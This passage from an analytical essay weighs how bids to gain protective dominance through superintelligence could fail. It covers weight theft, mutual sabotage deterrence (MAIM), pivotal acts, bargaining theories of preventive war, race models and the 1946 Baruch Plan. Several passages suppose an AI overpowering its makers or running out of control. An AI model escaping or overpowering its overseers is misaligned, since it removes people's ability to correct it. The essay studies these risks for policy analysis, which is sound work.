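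The essay's last step is too quick. A plausible chance of failure is not enough to condemn a bid, because the gain from success might outweigh the risk. In the previous section's worked example, the bid failed 60 per cent of the time but still lowered total risk when the harm left by failure was small. Mateusz makes a good case that the harm could be large but doesn't estimate it.

### Rivals catch up or steal the technology

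An article in Lawfare argues that military inventions spread quickly even before the digital era, and that AI will spread faster because digital technology is easier to copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that leading costs more than following if each improvement in AI requires more computing power and data than the last. A follower can also train its own system on the answers that the leader's system gives to ordinary customers, a technique called distillation.

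Theft is the quickest way to catch up. A trained AI model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop the best-resourced states. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. A thief would still need the skill to use and improve the model. The leader might also pull ahead again if its AI kept finding better ways to train its successors.

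Theft of the weights turns the leader's success into a stalemate, perhaps overnight. It is less clear whether the world is then more dangerous. The rival no longer has to fear immediate domination, which removes one reason for attacking. But there are now two powerful systems, and the people running the second may not know its faults, because they copied the weights but lack the experience of the staff who tested it. Each additional owner also adds to the risk of misuse and loss of control, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out can occur long after the first powerful AI appears, when the systems or the people in charge have changed.

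Guarding against theft adds to the secrecy that already makes it hard to prove a bid has ended, and makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the AI is safe.

### Rivals sabotage the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that if a state tried to gain sole dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it could succeed, covertly at first and by physical attack if necessary. Since every government knows this, none should dare to try, a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They think the world is already close to this condition and want states to make it more stable.

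The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations mathematically. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of succeeding and D the cost of the retaliation that follows if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, attacking pays only if

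V > D·(1 − π)/π

Waiting is safe, so a first strike with a 10 per cent chance of working makes sense only if the value of victory is more than nine times the harm from nuclear retaliation. As the chance of success (π) approaches zero, no victory is valuable enough to justify striking.

In the paper's race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loser has no such safeguard. If the leader controls its AI, the loser is dominated in every field and cannot retaliate. If the leader loses control, both are ruined. Waiting is therefore dangerous, and a state that wants to stop its rival must act before the rival finishes. This result depends on the assumption that the first AGI brings absolute domination. If a follower could keep its nuclear deterrent, waiting would again be fairly safe and the case for sabotage would be weaker.

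Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Sabotage might also fail, since the victim can rebuild data centres and move its work elsewhere. Mazarr, in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A project that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether the threats are credible, and adds that states could not monitor the limits they were meant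 to enforce.

The warning signs are also hard to read. AI improves by small steps, with no signal as clear as a missile launch, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would be supposed to act on. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two kinds of error. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid, or they might watch the chips and data centres and miss a more important new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. If each side also believes that the other may strike on poor evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

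In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist whether or not anyone adopted their proposals. They do name a limit, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that a limit can deter without being exact. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their limits, allow inspections and respond in stages, so that a small act of sabotage serves as a warning before a large one.

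Their reply works well against the charge that MAIM creates the instability, but less well against doubts about whether sabotage would stop a determined state. They concede that a rival might race regardless, but argue that the threat would still force it to spend resources on defence. That would slow the bid, but the project would also be better protected, harder to inspect and run by people who expected an attack.

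If the critics are right that threats of sabotage are not credible, such threats will stop fewer bids, and more will continue until something else stops them. If they are right that the warning signs are unreliable, rivals may attack projects that were never bids, and an ordinary company could end up at the centre of an international crisis. Sabotage that only partly works may be the worst outcome short of war, because the victim would have a grievance and still have most of its project.

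Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so that no single moment offers absolute dominance or a good reason for war. He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and make their societies and infrastructure better able to withstand attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also for RAND, proposes building resilience without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Such measures could reduce the damage from a failed bid, whatever their effect on the number of bids, because a state that can survive its rival's success has less reason to panic when the rival makes an attempt.

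### The project splits or halts

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch discussed AI developers who plan to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example by sabotage or threats. Critch argued that merely intending to carry out such a pivotal act does harm inside a project as well as outside it.

Such a developer must hire people who accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects these staff to distrust neighbouring institutions, which will stop cooperating in return. The staff then become hostile to each other too. As the organisation grows, its members know each other less well, some leave for competitors, and newcomers with ordinary opinions are suspected of wanting to abandon the plan. If the team does obtain a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before someone can intervene, and so may act rashly.

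Competitors already have reason to race against such a plan, and they will take more risks in that race. They also have reason to fear for their property and even their staff's physical safety, since an operation against their machines might go wrong. Secrecy gives limited protection because employees who change jobs take their knowledge of the plan with them.

These are predictions about how people would behave, and Critch does not compare organisations that had such intentions with those without them. He reports that the leading AI companies of the time did not seem to share the idea, although he had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported it. One commenter objected that the developers' attitude would hardly matter, because a truly aligned AGI would advise them whether to act alone. But competitors have to decide how to respond years before an AGI could give that advice, and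 they would have little reason to trust it.

Internal distrust alone could stop a bid. If a project's senior researchers resign over its purpose, they may found a competitor, leaving two projects where the people at each believe the other is dangerous.

Halting for safety reasons could be the least harmful ending. It requires what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call capability restraint, the ability to stop developing or using a system when tests show that it is unsafe. They argue that racing weakens this ability, and that much safety research is then wasted because nobody can act on the dangers it finds. A project that halts and publishes its evidence might persuade others to be careful. If it halts in secret, its rivals may hear only that the leader has slowed down, and see a chance to overtake it.

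### Could anything gentler work?

Supporters of pivotal acts reason that unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that if the first safe developer lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build it. Critch accepts both points but denies that the developer must therefore destroy its competitors' hardware. A company will probably have surprising capabilities well before it has AGI, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He agrees that humanity should have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning to build and use it themselves.

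Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that gentler measures would fail. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch's second essay on the subject, quotes his argument that no weak pivotal act exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. In his view, using AI to improve public debate might be pleasant, but it would not stop a careless company from building a dangerous AI six months later. His example of an act that would stop it is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI.

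Critch agrees that only an extremely powerful intervention could bring about the change, but concludes that no single organisation should attempt it alone. Many states and companies could each carry out part of it, in what he calls a pivotal process. His example is a more secure internet combined with a network of devices that shut down equipment running rogue AI. Different institutions would design, build and install these in their own territories. Because the change would come piece by piece, it would cause less alarm than one laboratory's secret plan, and it would not require staff willing to break into other companies' property. Critch considers this a safer and more practical aim, but does not predict that humanity will achieve it.

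Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounded mild because it was vague. He said someone would have to monitor the world's computers, control the devices and deal with countries that refused to take part. Rob Bensinger, another defender of pivotal acts, argued that every extra step and participant adds a point of failure and slows the most careful developers. He expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless someone completed a pivotal act or process first. He wrote that caution can make a project less likely to cause a disaster without reducing the overall chance of one. He compared this to American regulators early in the COVID-19 pandemic, who prevented harm from faulty tests by blocking testing but thereby allowed much more harm from the virus.

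This objection exposes a weakness in Critch's example, which would need some of the same surveillance and coercion as a pivotal act. It does not rebut his claim that the intention to act alone makes the race worse. The two sides also start from very different estimates of existential risk without a bid, and people who think that humanity is almost certainly doomed have little reason to worry about what a failed bid leaves behind. Suppose the risk without a bid is 90 per cent, and a successful protector would reduce it to 5 per cent. A bid with a 12 per cent chance of success would then be worth making even if every failure led to certain extinction, since total risk would fall to 88.6 per cent. If the risk without a bid were 20 per cent, the same bid would raise it to 88.6 per cent.

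### Why scenarios give no frequencies

Listing six ways to fail and one way to succeed does not make failure six times as likely as success. Writers can divide failure into as many stories as they like, and a detailed story often seems more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Writers also choose their stories for a purpose. Mateusz wants to discourage a race, Hendrycks and colleagues want to establish deterrence, and Critch wants developers to give up plans for unilateral force.

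Giving each scenario a probability would not be enough to estimate a bid's chance of success, because the causes of failure interact. Theft narrows the leader's advantage, which makes its government less willing to fight. A plateau gives rivals time to catch up. Suppose that each of the six obstacles has a 15 per cent chance of being present (an invented figure) and that any one of them would stop the bid. The bid succeeds 10 per cent of the time if no two obstacles ever occur together, about 38 per cent if they are independent, and 85 per cent if they always occur together. Scenario analysis doesn't provide the six probabilities or show how the obstacles depend on each other.

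## Theory of conflict: why rivals resist a bid meant to protect

The obstacles to a bid depend on each other in at least one predictable way. The better the bid's prospects look, the more reason rivals have to obstruct it, even when they know the bidder means well. Political scientists worked out why long before superintelligence became a policy question, while studying why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have.

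### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to defend itself can alarm its neighbours, because most weapons that can stop an attack can also support one. If the neighbours arm in reply, no state ends up safer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes this security dilemma as a result of having no authority above states. With such an authority, states could bind themselves to use their weapons only for defence.

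A protective singleton would end the security dilemma once it existed, because it would be an authority above all states. But the dilemma persists while someone is building it. States can sometimes reassure their neighbours by investing in fortifications, which threaten nobody. A protector, however, has to be stronger than every state that might build a dangerous weapon, so its power cannot be purely defensive.

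Fearon argues that the security dilemma does not explain war by itself. Because war is destructive, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that fighting would produce. Explaining war therefore requires identifying what prevents that agreement. Fearon does accept the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that the dilemma may foster arms races and competition for territory. An arms race is enough to make a failed bid harmful, since it can leave larger arsenals behind even without a war.

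Fearon argues that one of the two main reasons rational governments fail to reach a deal they both prefer to war is that they have private information and reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of its strength just by asserting it. Russia would have had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with a secret AI project faces a similar problem. It cannot prove what its system can do without giving away its methods, and if the system is weak, it may want to hide that.

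The other is the commitment problem, in which a promise would avert conflict but nobody can believe it because the promiser would later gain by breaking it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both problems create a significant risk of war before one state completes a superintelligence, and that the commitment problem matters more.

### A worked example

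Suppose two states divide a prize, such as territory, trade or influence, that is worth 1 every year. Each year counts 0.9 as much as the year before, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10 today. One state is preparing a protective bid. Its rival would win a war today with probability 0.4, and the winner would keep the prize permanently. War would also leave each side worse off by 0.1 every year, whoever won. War now is therefore worth (0.4 − 0.1) × 10, or 3.0, to the rival.

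Now suppose the bid will cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.05 by next year. The rival would then expect to lose more than it gained from a war, so it would have to accept whatever the bidder offered, even nothing. The bidder therefore can't credibly promise more next year, and the most it can offer is the whole prize this year, which is worth 1.0. The rival attacks because it expects 3.0 from attacking now.

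The outcome is different if the rival's chance falls by only 0.02 a year. Next year it could still fight for an expected 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today. The bidder can make up the difference by giving it 0.48 of this year's prize, and can do the same every year with slightly smaller shares. After seventeen or eighteen years the rival is as weak as in the first case, without a war.

| Rival's chance of winning next year | Value of war now | Best peaceful offer |
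|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no change) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.38 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.32 | 3.0 | just under 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Fearon's general condition for a preventive war is

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning this year and next, δ is the weight on next year (0.9), and C is the declining state's total cost of war (1.0 in the example). With p₁ at 0.6, the declining state attacks if p₂ will exceed about 0.68. A sudden loss of about eight percentage points is therefore enough to trigger an attack, but a much larger loss would not trigger one if it came slowly.

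*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) treats the losses from war as a fraction of what the winner gets. This raises the value of war now to the rival from 3.0 to 3.6, but does not change the outcome in either case. In Powell's version of the rule, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the prize minus what each side could secure by fighting. The surplus exists because war is wasteful, so peace can survive a larger shift when war would be more destructive. If war took 0.3 a year from each side in the example, it would be worth only 1.0 to the rival, no more than the peaceful offer.

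That limits what the theory predicts for nuclear powers. A full-scale war between them could do damage worth far more than 0.3 of the prize, and a rational rival would then submit even to a sudden loss of power. But the rival has less damaging ways to resist, including sabotage, which some writers propose as a deterrent. By the same reasoning, it should use them whenever it would lose less by doing so than they might save it. The theory therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting resistance than for expecting open war.

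### Why good intentions are not enough

The bidder in the example need not be hostile. Fearon assumes that both states understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the other side could dictate terms, not because it fears an invasion. Fearon illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled Saudi oil as well as Kuwait's, it would have had considerable leverage over a country that relied on oil.

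A protector might likewise never attack anyone and still settle every dispute over trade, borders or technology in its own favour. Suppose it instead offers the rival 0.4 of the prize this year and every year after. The rival needs only 0.3 a year to do as well as it would by fighting, so it would accept if it could rely on the promise. But if it expects nothing once the promise is broken, it should accept only if it thinks the promise is at least 72 per cent likely to hold. Even if the protector's current leaders are sincere, the rival could not hold their successors to the bargain.

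Rivals still have a motive to resist a bidder with good intentions. Convincing evidence that those intentions will last can weaken that motive, but it is much harder to provide than evidence that the bidder means well today.

The theory has some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Taylor was describing only wars that happened, and estimating how often a shift in power leads to war would also require counting the shifts that passed peacefully.

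### When the rival thinks the bid may fail

The rival in the example is certain that power will shift. A real bid might stall, and a rival that expects this has less to fear. Suppose the rival thinks that the bid will succeed within the year with probability s, and that its own chance of winning a war will stay at 0.4 if the bid fails. The share of this year's prize that keeps it from attacking is then

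0.3 + 2.7s

With no bid under way, the rival accepts 0.3 of the prize in return for peace. If it thinks the bid has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, it demands 0.57. At about 26 per cent it demands the whole prize, and above that no offer is enough.

Only the rival's opinion of the bid matters in this calculation. A project that could never work can provoke as much resistance as a promising one if the bidder boasts about it or the rival's intelligence service overrates it. The bidder often has reason to boast, because the project's funders also want to hear that it is close to success.

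After a failed bid, the rival's motive for preventive war depends on whether it expects another attempt. The motive disappears if the failure shows that no sudden shift in power is coming, but if the bidder keeps its laboratories and staff, the rival faces much the same choice the next year. Attacking would not necessarily prevent another bid. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused it. Bombing a data centre, for instance, delays the bid but leaves the bidder with the knowledge to start again.

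Powell describes two further problems that a failed bid could leave behind, one of which is the cost of permanent deterrence. States may prefer war if staying armed forever would cost them more than trying to eliminate the threat. A stalled bid that leaves both sides with expensive new forces could give them this motive for war years after the original fear has gone.

The other is an advantage to striking first. A state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack first, and if the advantage is large enough, that risk alone can make talking irrational. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that leaders have often reasoned in such stark terms, even in July 1914, and thinks that first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. Hostile code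 planted in power grids during a bid could make disputes harder to settle long after the bid ended.

### The trap in racing for superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman use this kind of reasoning to argue against the proposal that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. The proposal assumes that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Both assumptions are demanding. The first holds only if capability leaps suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and if the system can defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second holds only if governments are rational and care most about their own survival.

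If both hold, a racing state must avoid three dangers in turn: war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home. A rival might try to stop the project with a cyberattack or a conventional strike instead of an all-out nuclear attack, gambling that the conflict would stay limited. Anything strong enough to overpower a great power's armed forces could also overpower its maker, and racing takes time and researchers away from work on control. A hurried, secret project also gives the public little chance to prevent a coup.

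Security measures do not remove the danger of war. If spies can steal the work, rivals keep up and the project gains no decisive advantage. If they cannot, rivals may have no way to stop the project except force. Strict security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, which makes it easier to attack.

Critics of arms control often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each side wants to race only if the other will, as with these payoffs:

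| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspection could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. They also expect inspection to be feasible, because the project's data centres would be hard to hide and unlike most civilian ones. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

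The argument depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman expect even an unopposed race to end badly. Someone planning a protective bid would disagree. If a state believes that its protector would probably work and would also guard humanity against engineered pandemics and nuclear war, it might value racing alone at 12 and mutual restraint, which leaves those dangers in place, at 10. It would then race whatever it expected the other side to do. The trust dilemma therefore describes two frightened states better than it describes a state that thinks it can save the world.

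The payoffs also show how a failed bid could do lasting harm. They have no separate entry for a stalled project, because the 2 and the 1 are averages over all the possible outcomes of a race. But suppose two states are holding back, and one secretly tries to build superintelligence and fails. If the other now thinks there is less than a one-in-nine chance that the first will hold back, it will race, and the first will race in response. Each state's payoff falls from 10 to 1, even though both would still prefer mutual restraint and neither has gained a new weapon.

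### Can a bidder prove its restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"). They note that experts disagree widely about the danger of such a war, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who rate it highest and RAND researchers among those who rate it lowest.

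Two problems make it hard for a state to promise restraint credibly. The power-shift problem is that keeping the promise must still be in the state's interest after AI has made the state overwhelmingly strong. A trillion-dollar fine might restrain a government today but mean little once AI had multiplied the size of its economy. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Voters may choose a more aggressive president, or the same president may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

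A costly signal is an action that makes a state's promise more believable because it costs the state something. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds by when the state bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost. A state ties its hands when it arranges to bear a cost only if it breaks its word, for example by making a promise publicly so that breaking it would damage its reputation. It bears sunk costs immediately and instalment costs later, however it behaves. It also bears reducible costs immediately, but can recover them by behaving well.

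In their models, sunk and instalment costs do nothing to reassure a rival. An aggressive government will incur them to appear peaceful, just as a peaceful one would, because it gains even more if its rivals leave it alone until its AI is ready. It bears these costs whatever it does later, so they give it no reason to behave peacefully once it is dominant.

The other two kinds can work if the penalty for trampling is at least as large as the gain from it. In the basic version of the model, the signal then makes aggressive governments behave peacefully too, so it does not reveal which governments are peaceful. A large enough penalty is hard to find. Foreign governments may be unable to punish a state that no longer needs them, and American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

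One proposal, from Patell and Guest, is to keep a large stock of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest admit that a dominant United States might seize the chips first, although it would have to surprise the host and the victim at the same time.

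A foreclosure guarantee would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample its rivals. The United States might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to do so or reliably refuses to use them, but nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to be sure that no secret system existed, that the approved systems would not help design an unrestricted successor, and that ordinary research with them would not lead to new weapons.

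Protecting other states also conflicts with reassuring them, because a protector has to be able to stop a government that is building something dangerous, possibly by force. An AI that could never override another state would reassure everyone, but it could not shut down a secret weapons laboratory. Patell and Guest define restraint narrowly enough to allow some interventions of this kind, since closing a laboratory does not threaten a country's survival. The rival would still have to believe that a power strong enough to close its laboratories would never use that strength for anything else.

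Their more hopeful argument is that a rival does not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would abuse it. In their model, the rival refrains from war as long as the chance that the United States gains the advantage and abuses it is no greater than the harm of war divided by the harm of that abuse. Suppose war would be 30 per cent as harmful as the abuse. A rival that is certain the advantage is coming will attack unless it puts the chance of abuse at 30 per cent or less. If it thinks the advantage has only a 40 per cent chance of arriving, it can tolerate a 75 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it. A modest promise might then be enough, especially if the rival expects to catch up within a few years.

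The same argument suggests that reassurance should become easier after a bid fails, because the bidder has no overwhelming advantage that it could abuse. But the attempt is also evidence about the bidder's aims. A rival that thought abuse unlikely may change its mind after watching a government try to become unchallengeable, whatever reasons the government gave. Binding promises made before the bid could help, because the rival will have seen whether the government kept them under pressure.

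Signals meant to calm rivals could also make them react sooner. Patell and Guest suggest closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, but warn that new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons are near.

### Models of the race

Mathematical models of AI races go back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Roussel and colleagues call the first formal account of how competitors neglect safety to get ahead. In that model, catastrophe becomes more likely when competitors know too much about each other's progress. Two recent models seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race.

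In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins a prize V, while the other state gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. A state deciding whether to go first compares leading with following. Since the disaster would hit leader and follower alike, D drops out of the comparison, and the state prefers to lead whenever

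V > I/π

Judged on its own merits, deployment is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and each state would lose 100 in a disaster. The states will race for any prize above 1.25, although deployment is worth the risk only for a prize above 26.25. If each state would lose 200 in a disaster, the second figure rises to 51.25 and the first stays the same. A frightening accident would therefore slow the race only if it led governments to change the rewards, for instance by sharing the prize or making the leader post a large bond.

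According to the paper, a well-meaning state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to deploy first. The strength of this motive equals D times the difference in safety, so it grows with the severity of the possible disaster. With the numbers above, a state that believes its system is just over one percentage point safer would deploy even if there were no prize. If each state thinks its own system is safer, both will hurry to deploy.

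All of this assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. The paper contrasts its result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. According to the paper, the results differ because the RAND model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while its own model describes states already in one.

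In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the prospect of a large enough catastrophe stops the race. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if someone loses control of the AI. W is the winner's advantage, and when W is 1 the winner takes everything. A state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then certain to be safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

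The model's results for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty depend on C, the ratio of how bad losing control is to how good winning is. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

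The models reach different conclusions because they assume waiting has different effects. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely, so the size of the catastrophe affects its decision. In the other model, waiting changes only who deploys the dangerous system. Which model fits a real race depends on whether the rival would slow down if the leader did.

Neither model includes an outcome in which a bid fails and everyone survives in a more dangerous world. In both, somebody always builds the AI, and the result is either a safe victory or a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues name a related omission, that the losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence. Patell and Guest's formal games have the same gap, because the United States always gets its decisive advantage unless someone attacks first. Adding the missing outcome changes the two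 race models in different ways.

If 30 of the 80 percentage points of safe success in the suicide-region example are really stalls, the prize is less likely, and the value above which states race rises from 1.25 to 2. If a stall also does the leader 5 units of harm that the follower escapes, such as sanctions or a ruined reputation, that threshold rises to 5. But if the stall leaves both states in equal danger, the later harm cancels out as D did, however large it is. Leaving out stalls therefore makes states look more eager to race than they would be. Even with stalls included, a state in the model has no reason to care about harm it shares with its rival, which includes any increase in existential risk.

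The moratorium model leaves out failed attempts, which makes a pause look harder to agree on than it may be. Suppose that three attempts in ten produce no superintelligence whether the states race or pause, and that a stalled race leaves each state worse off by a fifth of the prize, while a stalled pause does no damage. The lower threshold then falls from 1.6 to about 0.9, so mutual restraint can survive with much less fear of losing control. The upper threshold stays at 8.9, because once the other state is racing, a stall harms this state whether or not it races too. The prospect of a harmful failure can therefore help prevent a race, but it gives a state almost no reason to leave one that has started.

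## Historical case evidence: the American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered to give them up, on certain conditions, if an international authority took control of atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the conditions, the talks failed, and both countries went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. This is the closest historical parallel to a failed bid for protective dominance. American officials proposed a body that would protect everyone from the most powerful weapon of the day while only their country had it, and a few prominent people wanted to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept.

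### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Proposals for international control came before the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and negotiate over it. That September two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how ideas that would normally have seemed naive became official policy within two years. People feared that another war would destroy whole cities, ordinary diplomacy had just failed catastrophically, and the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for control. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Soviet agreement.

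To prepare an American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority because the consultants had concluded that neither a ban on the bomb nor inspection would give enough security. Power stations and bombs need the same uranium and many of the same plants, so a country could legally do most of the work for a weapon.

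The authority would therefore own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still have power stations that used "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is impossible, though people believed in it at the time. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if it collapsed, no state would start the next arms race far ahead.

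The consultants admitted that their plan would hasten the end of the American monopoly, but wrote that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway.

### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want simply to deliver the consultants' proposals, and he changed them. In the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally block such a penalty, but Baruch wanted no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted to avoid delay because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

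Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, thought the veto was irrelevant because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote in the Security Council.

The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the system of control was working, but a survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet uranium, would come early. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process after giving up very little. Wallace compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

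Better drafting might not have helped. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have found targets for American bombers. Neither side could bind its future governments (the commitment problem again), so whichever side gave something up first would have taken most of the risk.

### The Soviet answer and the votes

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed Baruch's sequence. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would work out how to enforce the ban only after that, and each would punish violators under its own laws. The veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

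*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, follows the talks to their end. In December 1946 the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The Security Council sent the matter back. A second report won ten votes in September 1947, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In May 1948 the Commission reported a deadlock and asked to stop work, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but could not impose it. The talks continued until November 1949.

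Neither side was negotiating in earnest for most of this time. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and continued only for propaganda. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's files to make a similar case about the Soviets. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946, after a Soviet scientist warned that the country seemed to oppose all verification, he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway thinks the proposal was meant to help deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, and he doesn't take it as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement.

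### The end of the monopoly

The American arsenal was very small while the two sides argued over it. These figures come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | American warheads | Total power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
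| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |

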